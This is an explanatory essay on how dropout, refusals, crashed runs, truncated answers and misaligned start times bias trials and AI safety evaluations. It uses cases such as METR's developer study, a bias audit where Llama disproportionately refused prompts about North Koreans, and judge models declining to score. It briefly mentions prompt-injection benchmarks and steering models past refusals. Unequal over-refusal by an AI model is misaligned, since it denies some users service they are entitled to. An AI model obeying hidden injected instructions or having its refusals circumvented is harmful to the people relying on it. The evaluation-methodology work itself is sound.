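Twenty-five people left early or attended fewer than 35 sessions, 12 from the internet arm and 13 from the language model arm. The main analysis included them and counted any task they hadn't completed as a failure. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2 percent) achieved the primary outcome, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the language models could have made success much rarer or more than twice as common.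 Leaving out the 25 people hardly changes the result, because none of them had achieved the primary outcome.

It matters more for growing cells:

| People counted | Success with language models | Success with internet only | Difference | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
| Those who attended enough | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points | 0.025 |
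| Those who did not | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | −1.3 points | |

The benefit of AI is significant at the 5 percent level in the per-protocol analysis but not in the intention-to-treat analysis, which includes the people who dropped out. The dropouts had almost the same low success rate in both arms, so including them brings the arms closer together and reduces the difference by about a fifth. The standard error stays at nearly 8 points, so the difference falls from 2.2 standard errors to 1.7. Unequal dropout can't explain the change, since the arms lost almost the same number of people.

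The two results differ less than the p-values suggest. The interval for the difference runs from −2 to 28 points with everyone counted and from 1 to 32 points in the per-protocol analysis. One more success in the language model arm would have lowered the p-value for the full analysis to about 0.04. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only a benefit from AI, and two-sided tests would roughly double both p-values. Hong and colleagues didn't correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each reflects a distinct skill.

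The full analysis is the better guide to how many beginners would succeed if they had AI, because someone who gives up has not made a virus. But some participants may have left for reasons that wouldn't stop a determined attacker, such as a new job, and counting them as failures understates how much AI helps determined people. The per-protocol analysis comes closer to measuring that help, but it is fair only if the same sort of people would have kept attending in either arm. If AI kept some struggling participants from quitting, it would look less helpful among the people who attended. The attenders in the two arms started with similar experience of biology, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale, which is mildly reassuring.

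When measuring speed, Hong and colleagues counted dropouts as unfinished until the day they left and ignored them afterwards. On this measure, people with language models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, with an interval from one to 11 days. This method assumes that dropouts would have succeeded at the same pace as people who stayed, which seems optimistic for both arms.

### Testing a safeguard with the same design

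The Active Site trial measured what AI adds to beginners' ability. It had no arm with the safety classifiers on, so it doesn't show how well any safeguard works. Researchers could add one and compare it with the arm that had them off, using the internet-only arm as a baseline to calculate how much of AI's contribution the classifiers remove.

A small precedent is the three-arm trial that Anthropic reported in 2024, listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The trial involved 30 experts and two versions of Claude 3, the ordinary one and one trained only to be helpful, and found no significant benefit from AI. Such a trial can't measure a safeguard's effect very well if AI contributes little to begin with. The Active Site trial would have had the same problem with its primary outcome, so a test of the classifiers would need easier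 tasks, credit for partial progress or more capable models.

Dropout would be harder to interpret in such a trial, because a safeguard can work by making people give up. Suppose each arm has 100 people. Without the safeguard, 40 succeed and 10 leave. With it, 25 succeed and 30 leave, most of them frustrated by refusals. Among all participants, the safeguard cuts success from 40 to 25 percent, a reduction of 38 percent. Among those who stayed, success falls from 40 of 90 to 25 of 70, a reduction of 20 percent. The second calculation, a per-protocol analysis, makes the safeguard look weaker because it leaves out people the safeguard stopped.

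Counting everyone could also make the safeguard look stronger than it is. If the frustrated participants would have switched to another company's model outside the trial, some of them might have succeeded with it. Researchers could ask people who drop out what they would have done next, or let participants choose from several AI systems.

### Developers who would not work without AI

People can also avoid an arm they dislike before anyone assigns them to it. In an update, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains how this undermined its experiment on whether AI speeds up experienced software developers. Developers list tasks they plan to do, and METR then randomly allows or forbids AI for each one. In the first version, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent.

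METR started a new version in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 returning from the first version | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 newly recruited | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR considers these results unreliable. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

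These losses happened before random assignment, so they change the population to which the result applies but don't make the arms different from each other. Suppose AI saves 10 percent of the time on half of all tasks and 50 percent on the other half, and all tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is 30 percent. If developers withhold half of the tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving will be 23 percent even in a perfectly randomised experiment, and if they withhold all of them it will be 10 percent.

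In METR's study, some developers were also less likely to finish tasks assigned without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest ones, the remaining tasks without AI would be unusually quick, and AI would seem to save less time than it does. METR thinks this problem was less severe than that of the withheld tasks. It concludes that its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds up these developers, although it calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the effect.

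An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives some idea of how much selection could matter. It estimates a 6 percent time saving across the whole dataset, with 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5 percent on the others. The estimate rises to about 20 percent if half of the tasks and developers were missing and AI would have helped them about as much as it did in the most favourable cases in the data. TFD deliberately chose these assumptions to favour a large speedup, so 20 percent isn't a best guess. It isn't an upper limit either, because AI may help more with the missing tasks than with any in the data.

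METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none, which would give developers less reason to withhold particular tasks but more reason to refuse to take part.

A trial of a stricter chatbot could have a similar problem if the heaviest users refuse to join. The trial would understate the average benefit if the safeguard helps heavy users most, and overstate it if heavy users are the most likely to find a way around the safeguard.

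### Dropout in trials of safeguards

Several recent trials have tested safeguards or similar measures on human users. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that tried to change their views on a policy. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when participants saw no disclosure, 13.1 when a label identified it as AI, and 6.3 when they also saw its instructions to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings given before a similar conversation and found they cut persuasion by about 46 percent.

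Two other trials ran longer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 Americans to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to a control group without AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03).

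| Intervention | Duration | Participants lost after assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about persuasion, first study | One conversation | 1.2% with no warning, 0.9% with a general one |
| Warning about persuasion, second study | One conversation | 7.9% with no warning, 10.3% with a general one, 11.6% with a specific one |
| Disclosure | One conversation | 6.3% with none, 8.2% with the AI label, 8.1% with the label and instructions |
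| Different styles of AI | Three weeks | 10% without AI, 15.7% with AI |
| Giving up AI | Two weeks | 25.7% in the one-day arm, 14.1% in the two-week arm |

Dropout is very unlikely to explain the result for disclosure. About 44 people left the arm that saw the chatbot's instructions, and they would have had to shift by about 84 points each to raise that arm's average shift to the control arm's 12.6 points. Ten people in that arm left at the disclosure screen or just after it, compared with five in the arm with only the label, so a few may have left because of what they read. If they were the most resistant to persuasion, the trial slightly understates the benefit of disclosure. Outside a trial, leaving the conversation would protect them, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their design can't measure this.

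The trial of AI styles reports no significant difference in dropout between arms (p = 0.36), but that test appears to compare only the three AI arms. If the four arms were of equal size, the gap between dropout rates of 15.7 and 10 percent would have a p-value of about 0.01. People in the AI arms had to complete 12 sessions, while the control group only had to fill in two surveys. If people who disliked the sessions left, AI would look better than it should against the control group. Comparisons between a sycophantic and a neutral AI are therefore more reliable than comparisons with no AI.

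In the trial of giving up AI, more people dropped out of the one-day arm than the two-week arm, even though its task was easier, probably because the bonus for complying was only $5.71, compared with $80 for two weeks. The one-day arm was the control group, and Zhao and colleagues had asked it to give up AI partly to keep dropout even. They used a statistical model that assumes people who dropped out resemble those who stayed and had the same recorded answers. A second method, which gave more weight to people similar to the dropouts, produced similar results.

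The result would still be sensitive to a small departure from that assumption. Suppose the extra 12 percent of people who left the control arm had become less lonely than the controls who stayed, and the other leavers were alike in both arms. The gap would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations to explain the entire effect, which seems unlikely, but a gap of less than 0.1 would make the effect non-significant. If the missing controls had instead become lonelier, the true benefit of giving up AI would be larger than the estimate. Some participants also used AI when they had promised not to, which probably shrank the estimate. Of those who finished the two-week arm, 19 percent did this, compared with 8 percent in the one-day arm.

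Some trials analyse only the people who finish. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) lost 12 of 90 people from its chatbot arm and 16 of 93 from its control arm, and excluded them from the analysis as planned. Planning the exclusion stops researchers from choosing it because they like the result, but it doesn't make the remaining groups comparable.

The main analysis in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) included people who dropped out and assumed that their beliefs hadn't changed. Thirty-two people dropped out of the arm in which a chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory, three dropped out of an arm with an irrelevant conversation, and none dropped out of an arm that read a list of facts. The assumption understates the chatbot's benefit if it had started to persuade the people who left, and overstates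 it if they left because the argument had hardened their views. The researchers also calculated worst-case bounds, which excluded zero for every effect that was significant in the main analysis.

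## Model outputs that are left out of the score

Tests of models lose data much as trials lose participants. An agent crashes halfway through a task, a filter blocks an answer, a model runs out of time, or the scoring script can't read an answer's format. In each case, the outcome is missing because a planned measurement produced no usable score. Testers often treat refusals as missing outcomes too, although a refusal is something the model did and may be what the developer wanted.

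A scoring script can drop outputs that have no score, count them as harmless, or count them as failures. As with people who leave a trial, dropping them avoids bias only if the reason they are missing is unrelated to the scores they would have received. But an intervention can change which outputs get scored, so that the scored outputs in the two arms are responses to different kinds of request. An intention-to-treat analysis must assign a value to every missing outcome, and the result can depend heavily on that value.

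### One hundred crashed runs

Suppose a team tests an AI agent on 1,000 similar tasks, randomly assigning 500 to be run with a safeguard and 500 without it. Without the safeguard, every run finishes and 50 break a rule, a rate of 10 percent. With it, 100 runs crash, and 20 of the 400 that finish break a rule. If the team ignores the crashes, it will report a rate of 5 percent and conclude that the safeguard halves rule-breaking.

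The rate with the safeguard is 20 in 500, or 4 percent, if none of the crashed runs would have broken a rule, and 120 in 500, or 24 percent, if all of them would have. Under these worst-case bounds, the safeguard's effect is between a reduction of 6 percentage points and an increase of 14. The bounds require no assumption about the crashed runs, but they leave out random error. Including it widens the range for the rate with the safeguard to about 2 to 28 percent. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of missing outcomes, so 5 percent missing in one arm could account for an effect of 4 points.

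The team can also calculate what violation rate among the crashed runs would cancel the benefit. It is 30 violations in 100 runs, six times the rate among the runs that finished. A rate that high seems unlikely if an unreliable server caused the crashes, but it is quite possible if they happened because the safeguard uses up memory on long tasks, since long tasks also give the agent more chances to break a rule.

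Lee's trimming bounds estimate the safeguard's effect only on runs that would finish with or without it. The economist David Lee developed them to study how a job training programme affected wages, which exist only for people who find work. The method assumes random assignment and monotonicity, which here means that any run that finishes with the safeguard would also have finished without it.

Under monotonicity, all 400 runs that finished with the safeguard would also have finished without it, and 5 percent of them broke a rule. About 400 of the 500 runs without the safeguard would also have finished with it, but nobody knows which. The team removes 100 runs from that arm in the two most extreme ways. If the removed runs contain no violations, 50 remain among 400 runs, or 12.5 percent, and the safeguard lowers the rate by 7.5 points. If the removed runs contain all 50 violations, the remaining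 rate is zero and the safeguard raises it by 5 points. The effect is between −7.5 and +5 points. In general, the share of runs to remove is 1 − p₁/p₀, where p₁ and p₀ are the shares that finish with and without the safeguard. In this example it is 1 − 0.8/1, or 20 percent.

Monotonicity is plausible in this case because no run crashed without the safeguard, so the safeguard had almost no crashes to prevent. The assumption matters more if both arms lose runs. If 450 of 500 runs had finished without the safeguard and 400 of 500 with it, monotonicity would imply that 400 in every 500 would finish with or without the safeguard. Without that assumption, the number could be as low as 350, and the bounds would be wider.

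Running the same 500 tasks in both arms can narrow the bounds a lot, because the team can then check how the 100 tasks that crashed with the safeguard turned out without it. If those 100 tasks account for 10 of the 50 violations without the safeguard, the other 400 had a violation rate of 10 percent without it and 5 percent with it. If they account for 40, the other 400 had a rate of only 2.5 percent without it, and the safeguard appears to have doubled rule-breaking. The team would need several runs per task to be confident, because agents behave differently from one run to the next and a task that crashed once might finish the next time.

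### Five ways to handle a refusal

According to *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026), the drug-trial guideline ICH E9(R1) describes five strategies for handling interrupting events. A refusal is such an event, whereas a failed test server only causes missing data. A crash that the safeguard causes is probably better treated as an interrupting event too, since it would happen in real use.

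To see how much the strategy can matter, suppose a team tests safety training on 1,000 conversations with simulated users. The untrained model never refuses, and it gives a harmful answer in 200 conversations (20 percent). The trained model completes 600 conversations without refusing and gives a harmful answer in 60 of them. It refuses at some point in the other 400, including 20 in which it gave a harmful answer before refusing. The table adds invented results for what happens after the refusals.

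| Way to handle a refusal | Name in the guideline | What the team counts | Rate after training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as an outcome | Composite variable | Any conversation with a refusal as safe | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 70% |
| Follow it through | Treatment policy | Harmful answers by the end, including those that users get by rephrasing | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 40% |
| Suppose it away | Hypothetical | Harmful answers the model would give if it could not refuse | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 15% |
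| Measure only up to it | While on treatment | Harmful answers before any refusal | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 60% |
| Restrict to conversations that both models would answer | Principal stratum | Harmful answers in those 600 conversations, where the untrained model gave 90 | 60 of 600 (10%), down from 15% | 33% |

All five reductions measure the effect of the same training. A company that runs a chat service would probably care most about what users eventually get. To measure that, testers have to continue after a refusal, which single-prompt benchmarks don't do. The hypothetical rate matters most if someone might steal the model, but it is the hardest to measure because testers have to alter the model or find a way around its refusals.

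Counting a refusal as an outcome is simple, but someone has to separate good refusals, such as refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent, from bad ones, such as refusing to explain how to treat a burn. In the table, this strategy also counts 20 conversations as safe even though the model had already given a harmful answer.

Measuring only up to the refusal favours whichever model stops sooner. Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, discuss the same problem in trials that measure patients' quality of life for as long as they live. Such a comparison covers different lengths of time in each arm, so it can show a difference even when the treatment has no direct effect on quality of life. Similarly, training that left every answer unchanged but ended each conversation halfway would roughly halve the number of harmful answers. Zhao, Stensrud and Wang propose comparing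 patients only over the time they would survive under either treatment. For chatbots, if one model stops at the fourth turn, testers would compare only the first four turns from both.

Fang and Jin (2025), in *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, add a sixth strategy, called competing risk, for studies that measure the time until an event. It suits tests that measure how long an agent runs before it first breaks a rule. A crash makes later violations impossible, so testers count only violations before it.

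### Truncation by death

Restricting the comparison to cases that both models would answer is the strategy that medical statisticians often recommend for "truncation by death". *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* (Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki, 2026) gives the example of a randomised trial that measures quality of life after one year. Patients who have died have no quality of life to measure. Some people would survive with or without the treatment, some only with it, some only without it, and some would die either way. The survivors in the treated arm include people whom the treatment saved, while those in the control arm don't, so comparing survivors means comparing different kinds of people.

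Suppose 60 of every 100 patients would survive either way, and their quality of life averages 80 out of 100. Another 20 are frailer and survive only with the drug, with an average of 40. If the drug has no effect on anyone's quality of life, it will still look harmful, because survivors will average 80 without the drug and 70 with it, when the frailer patients are included.

Refusals can produce the same illusion in either direction. A model trained to refuse blatantly dangerous requests still answers subtler ones. If it often gives harmful answers to these, the harmful share of its answers could rise even though it gives fewer harmful answers in total. If subtle requests rarely lead to harmful answers, that share would fall even if the model answered them exactly as before.

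Comparing treatments among people who would survive under either treatment is fair, but Zhao, Stensrud and Wang point out that doctors can't identify these people, who are often healthier than the average patient. Advice based on them might be wrong for everyone else. AI testers, however, can put the same prompt to both models many times and see which prompts both answer. They can also sometimes make a model answer a prompt it had refused, whereas a dead patient's quality of life is arguably undefined.

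If an evaluation excludes prompts that some models refuse, its result applies only to the remaining prompts. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models and found that two dilemmas about veterinary medicine triggered refusals from particular companies' models. Huang analysed those two separately and based the main comparison on the other 18. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves out the dilemmas where the models differed most obviously in their willingness to answer.

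### What *Refusal Is Not Scored* found

Researchers who test models for bias often discard refusals before scoring, because a reply like "I can't assist with that request" contains almost nothing to score. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) shows that discarding refusals can hide unequal treatment, and that simply putting them back can make the problem worse.

Kashif and colleagues used prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set asked how the model would feel about things like renting a room to such a person, and the other asked what someone should do in situations like allocating housing assistance. Three small open models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, together gave 360 responses to each set. A filter based on typical refusal phrases and short length removed 158 of the 720 responses. Kashif and colleagues count 154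 of these as confirmed refusals, all from Llama, with 63 in the first set and 91 in the second.

| Prompts | Llama's refusals about North Koreans | Llama's refusals about Americans | Ratio (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model would feel | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 (1.52 to 3.31) |
| What someone should do | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07) |

In the second set, the original refusal filter missed 20 of Llama's refusals about North Koreans because they used a curly apostrophe in "can't" and the filter recognised only straight ones. Without a correction, the ratio would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

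Kashif and colleagues then scored the responses with seven instruments, first without the refusals and then with them. Two were dictionaries of biased or hateful words (Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex), one was a classifier trained on toxic comments (toxic-bert), and four were language models acting as judges. The table shows how much bias the more informative instruments found in responses about North Koreans, relative to responses about Americans:

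| Instrument | First set, refusals left out | First set, refusals included | Second set, refusals left out | Second set, refusals included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | Undefined | Undefined |

Including the refusals made the models look less biased against the group that Llama refused more often. In the first set, 43 of the 180 responses about North Koreans were refusals, compared with 20 of the 180 about Americans. If every refusal scores zero, including them lowers the North Korean average by 24 percent and the American average by 11 percent, which cuts the ratio between them by about 14 percent. In the Llama judge's scores, the ratio fell by 15 percent.

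HurtLex seems to be an exception, but only because the software splits "can't" into "can" and "t". HurtLex lists "can" as an offensive word, so every refusal counted as hateful. With that entry removed, the ratios including refusals fell to 0.77 and 0.97. The toxicity classifier flagged no refusals, and the two Gemma judges flagged most responses whether or not they were refusals.

The Llama judge flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, and 10 of its explanations described the refusal itself as unequal service, including some for refusals of American prompts. A more accurate judge wouldn't solve the problem, because evaluating one response at a time can't show which group the model refuses more often. Kashif and colleagues recommend that audits report the refusal rate for each group next to the bias in completed answers. They also suggest a separate category for answers that begin with a disclaimer,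 which were more common for Americans (28 of 160) than for North Koreans (8 of 137).

The study shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how common it is. Only one model refused, all three were small, and the prompts were designed to provoke bias. Llama may have refused prompts about North Koreans because of sanctions, which would be a different problem from prejudice, but the scoring problem would exist whatever the reason for the refusals. If safety training made a model refuse like this and changed none of its other answers, the training would appear to reduce bias against North Koreans in an audit that included the refusals.

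Kashif and colleagues describe work by Himelstein and others, who steer a model past its refusals and then score what it writes. This approach, called the hypothetical strategy, can reveal biases that refusals conceal, but it doesn't measure the harm of being refused.

### Judges that refuse

Outcomes can also be missing because the judge declines to give a verdict. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how often 25 language models changed their verdicts on the same items between two wordings of the instructions. One task was to decide which of two passages about COVID-19 was more relevant to a query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of these requests, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none.

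Sonnet's 1,000 calls on this task produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 answers that the script couldn't read. Counting the refusals as unreadable answers would have put Sonnet's format error rate at 41.7 percent. With refusals excluded, the rate was 22.4 percent.

Bellibatlu and colleagues leave out pairs with a refusal when they calculate how often a judge agrees with itself, since a judge that gave no verdict hasn't contradicted itself. They count unreadable answers as disagreement. They recognise that leaving out refusals can bias the result, because the rewording under study can determine whether the judge answers, and therefore which pairs remain. The result was unknown for 130 of 500 Sonnet pairs, so their worst-case bounds for Sonnet's agreement with itself are 49 and 75 percent. They also recalculated the effect of rewording on the 187 items, out of 250, that all three Claude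 models had answered under both wordings. The estimates hardly changed, so comparing the judges on different items wasn't the main problem.

In a safety test, a judge is probably most likely to decline to score the worst outputs. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts before safety training and 50 afterwards, and the judge declines to score 40 percent of the harmful answers but scores everything else. If the testers drop the unscored answers, the measured rates are 60 in 960 (6.3 percent) and 30 in 980 (3.1 percent). The relative reduction is still about half, but the absolute reduction shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.2. If the judge declines a larger share of the harmful answers from before safety training because they are more graphic, the relative reduction shrinks as well.

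### Unreadable answers and failed attempts

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one of these, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues required at least 90 percent of a model's answers to be readable, so they excluded Qwen3-32B from R-Judge because 21 percent of its output was unreadable. In a later round, GPT-5 failed the same check, with only 20.1 percent of its verdicts readable. The rule keeps very unreliable scores out of the ranking, but it also limits the ranking to models that follow the format well.

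Wang and colleagues handled InjecAgent, a test of whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, more informatively. They reported each model's resistance among its valid outputs and then recalculated it with every invalid output counted as a successful attack or as safe. Some of the results were:

| Model | Valid outputs | Resistance among valid outputs | If invalid outputs are successful attacks | If invalid outputs are safe |
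|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 300 of 300 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Nova-Lite | 291 of 300 | 88.3% | 85.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 248 of 300 | 94.0% | 77.7% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 of 300 | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |

GPT-4.1-nano appears safer than Nova-Lite if invalid outputs are dropped or counted as safe, but less safe if they are counted as attacks. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 31.9 percent is too uncertain to mean much. More capable models tended to produce more valid outputs (rank correlation 0.55), so the missing outcomes weren't random. Wang and colleagues' main conclusions about how the benchmarks relate to other measures held under all three ways of handling invalid outputs, although the correlations changed in size.

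An intervention that makes an agent worse at completing tasks can also appear to make it safer. AgentHarm, another benchmark in the audit, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. This scoring is reasonable for measuring how much damage the agent does today, but it overstates the intervention's benefit if better tools would let the same agent succeed.

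Refusals cause the opposite problem in tests of dangerous capabilities. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the reasons agents score below their true ability. Some agents refuse outright and others stop working without explanation, and both kinds of run usually count as failures. A developer could then conclude that safety training had removed a dangerous skill when it had only made the model less willing to use it. Kirgis and colleagues argue that testers need to read the logs of agents' runs, because a score of zero doesn't show whether the agent refused, timed out or didn't know how to proceed.

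### Answers that hit a length limit

Testers usually limit the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can produce per answer. Reasoning models write out their working first, so a limit that was generous for older models can cut them off before they answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that such an attempt scores zero even if the model was on its way to the right answer.

A length limit can cut off a large share of responses, and that share can differ between the models being compared. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the limit cut off 65 percent of responses on one widely used knowledge test and 57 percent on a medical one. *LatentMD* (2026) reports that the same limit cut off 12 to 13 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses but none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, mainly because Gemini's answers were two to three times as long. That study excludes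 the cut-off responses from its scores.

Safety training can also change the length of answers. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions about dangerous pathogens correctly, and training makes it reason for longer about whether to help, so that 20 percent of its answers hit the length limit. If unfinished answers count as wrong and the cut-offs are unrelated to whether the model would have answered correctly, its score drops to 48 percent although its knowledge is unchanged. On a test of harmful compliance, cut-offs can instead make the training look less effective than it is. Short refusals never hit the limit, while long, detailed harmful answers often do. If the testers discard unfinished answers, they remove more harmful answers from the untrained model's results than from the trained model's.

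The obvious remedy is to raise the token limit. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), raising it from 1,024 to 5,120 reduced the share of cut-off responses from 9.6 to 3.2 percent. The test was meant to identify problems of a certain difficulty, and the higher limit changed the selection no more than repeating the test did. Cut-offs therefore don't always affect the result, but the researchers had to run the test at both limits to find this out.

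Some researchers set a maximum share of cut-off answers instead. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* recommends keeping it below 5 percent. *Seeking in Space* (2026), a test of how models explore simulated spaces, scores cut-off responses as unanswered and leaves a result out of the ranking if more than 15 percent of its responses are cut off. Thresholds like these are adequate for large differences between models but too loose for a safety effect of 4 points, unless the testers also check how the cut-off answers affect the result.

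*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) checks whether cut-off trials distort the score by multiplying their share of all trials by the difference in pass rates between cut-off and complete trials. It flags results where the product is 4 points or more. The paper calls this product an upper bound on the distortion, but it is only the difference between the pass rate with the cut-off trials and the rate without them. Suppose a limit cuts off 10 percent of answers and the judge passes 90 percent of both kinds. The product is zero, but if every cut-off answer would have become harmful in its next paragraph, the true pass rate is 81 percent.

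*TAF-MED* (2026), a study of how models' refusals hold up when users say they plan to treat themselves, keeps answers cut off by the length limit in its main analysis, then repeats the analysis without them. It reports which models and turns the limit affected and whether the ranking of the models changed. These checks take little work and would reveal many problems, but they can't show what the models would have written next. To find that out, testers have to rerun the affected prompts with a higher limit.

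## Groups that start the clock at different times

A study can mislead if it starts counting outcomes at a different point in each arm, even if it keeps every participant and scores every output. Time zero is the moment from which a study counts outcomes for a person or an account. That should also be when the person or account meets the conditions for entering the study and is assigned to an arm. This happens almost automatically in randomised trials, because researchers check eligibility, randomise and start counting at about the same time.

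Someone who analyses logs afterwards has to choose these dates, and can easily choose badly. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which over 75 percent had at least one avoidable bias because the dates didn't match. *Target Trial Emulation Potential and Pitfalls* (Hubbard, 2024) gives the example of a two-dose vaccine. If researchers start follow-up at the first dose but define the vaccinated group as people who got the second, nobody in that group can have died between doses. If they assign people to groups at the first dose but start follow-up at the second, they include only people who came back for it.

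### Heart transplants and Oscar winners

Immortal time is follow-up time in which members of a group could not have had the outcome because of how researchers defined the group. For example, when researchers define the vaccinated group by the second dose, the weeks between doses are immortal time, because anyone who died in those weeks ended up in the other group.

Early research on heart transplants had this fault. Programmes at Baylor and Stanford both concluded that transplants extended life. *Nonparametric Tests of Independence for Censored Data* (Brown, Hollander and Korwar, 1973) recounts Gail's objection that both had compared transplant patients with candidates who died before a donor heart was found. Patients had to survive the wait to get a transplant, so all deaths during the wait counted in the group without transplants, which biased the comparison in favour of transplants.

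*Understanding Landmarking and Its Relation with Time-Dependent Cox Regression* describes a later version of the Stanford data, in which 45 of the 69 patients who received a transplant died (65 percent), compared with 30 of the 34 who didn't receive one (88 percent). This simple comparison can be misleading because some of the 34 may have gone without a transplant only because they died first. Turnbull, Brown and Hu reanalysed the data available in March 1973 and found that transplant patients' survival was consistent with what candidates had experienced before surgery. They couldn't tell whether the operation extended life, because they had too little long-term data on patients who were still waiting.

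The same bias is easier to measure in a study of film actors. Redelmeier and Singh reported in 2001 that Oscar winners lived 3.9 years longer than actors of the same sex and similar age who had appeared in nominated films but never received a nomination. Sylvestre, Huszti and Hanley pointed out in *Do Oscar Winners Live Longer than Less Successful Peers?* (2006) that the main analysis treated winners as winners from birth, although they had to live long enough to win. Fifteen of the winners had not yet won by age 65, and 145 of the nonwinners had died by that age.

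When Sylvestre and colleagues counted each winner as a nonwinner until the first win, the estimated reduction in the death rate fell from 26 to 15 percent, with an interval from −5 to 32 percent. They also used a computer to assign imaginary Oscars at random. These couldn't have affected anyone's health, but when the researchers ignored immortal time, the imaginary winners still seemed to live 1.7 years longer than the actors without nominations.

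They summarize the corrected advantage as about 1 year. That figure isn't directly comparable with the original 3.9 years, because it counts only years lived up to 2001, when more than half of the winners were still alive. The bias was real, but it may not explain the whole gap. In *Long-term mortality of academy award winning actors and actresses*, Redelmeier and Singh (2022) repeated the study with 2,111 performers and a model that updates each person's status over time. They found an advantage of 5.1 years (interval 3.0 to 7.2). Winners may differ from other actors in many ways besides the prize, so the cause of the gap is still unclear.

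Lead time bias is a separate problem, in which earlier detection makes people seem to live longer with a disease. If a cancer would cause symptoms at 67 and death at 70, the patient survives three years from diagnosis. A screening test that finds the cancer at 64 raises this to six years, even if the patient still dies at 70. The patient could have died at any point in those six years, so none of them are immortal time. A chatbot company could make a similar mistake when testing a new tool for detecting risky accounts. If the tool flags an account on day 20 instead of day 40, and a harmful incident happens on day 50 either way, the time from flag to incident triples. Counting from sign-up would correctly show no improvement.

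### A useless safeguard on 1,000 accounts

Suppose 1,000 new accounts each have a 1 percent chance per day of a first harmful incident. After 30 days, about 740 are still free of incidents, because 0.99³⁰ is about 0.74. The company then gives a random half of these a safeguard that does nothing. Over the next 60 days, about 168 of the 370 accounts in each half have an incident, because 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ is about 45 percent.

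If an analyst counts incidents over the 90 days from sign-up, the 370 protected accounts have 168, or 45 percent. The other 630 accounts, which include the 260 that had an incident in the first 30 days, have 428, or 68 percent. The useless safeguard therefore appears to prevent a third of incidents. Even a safeguard that increased the daily risk would appear to help, as long as it raised the risk from 1 percent to less than about 1.9 percent.

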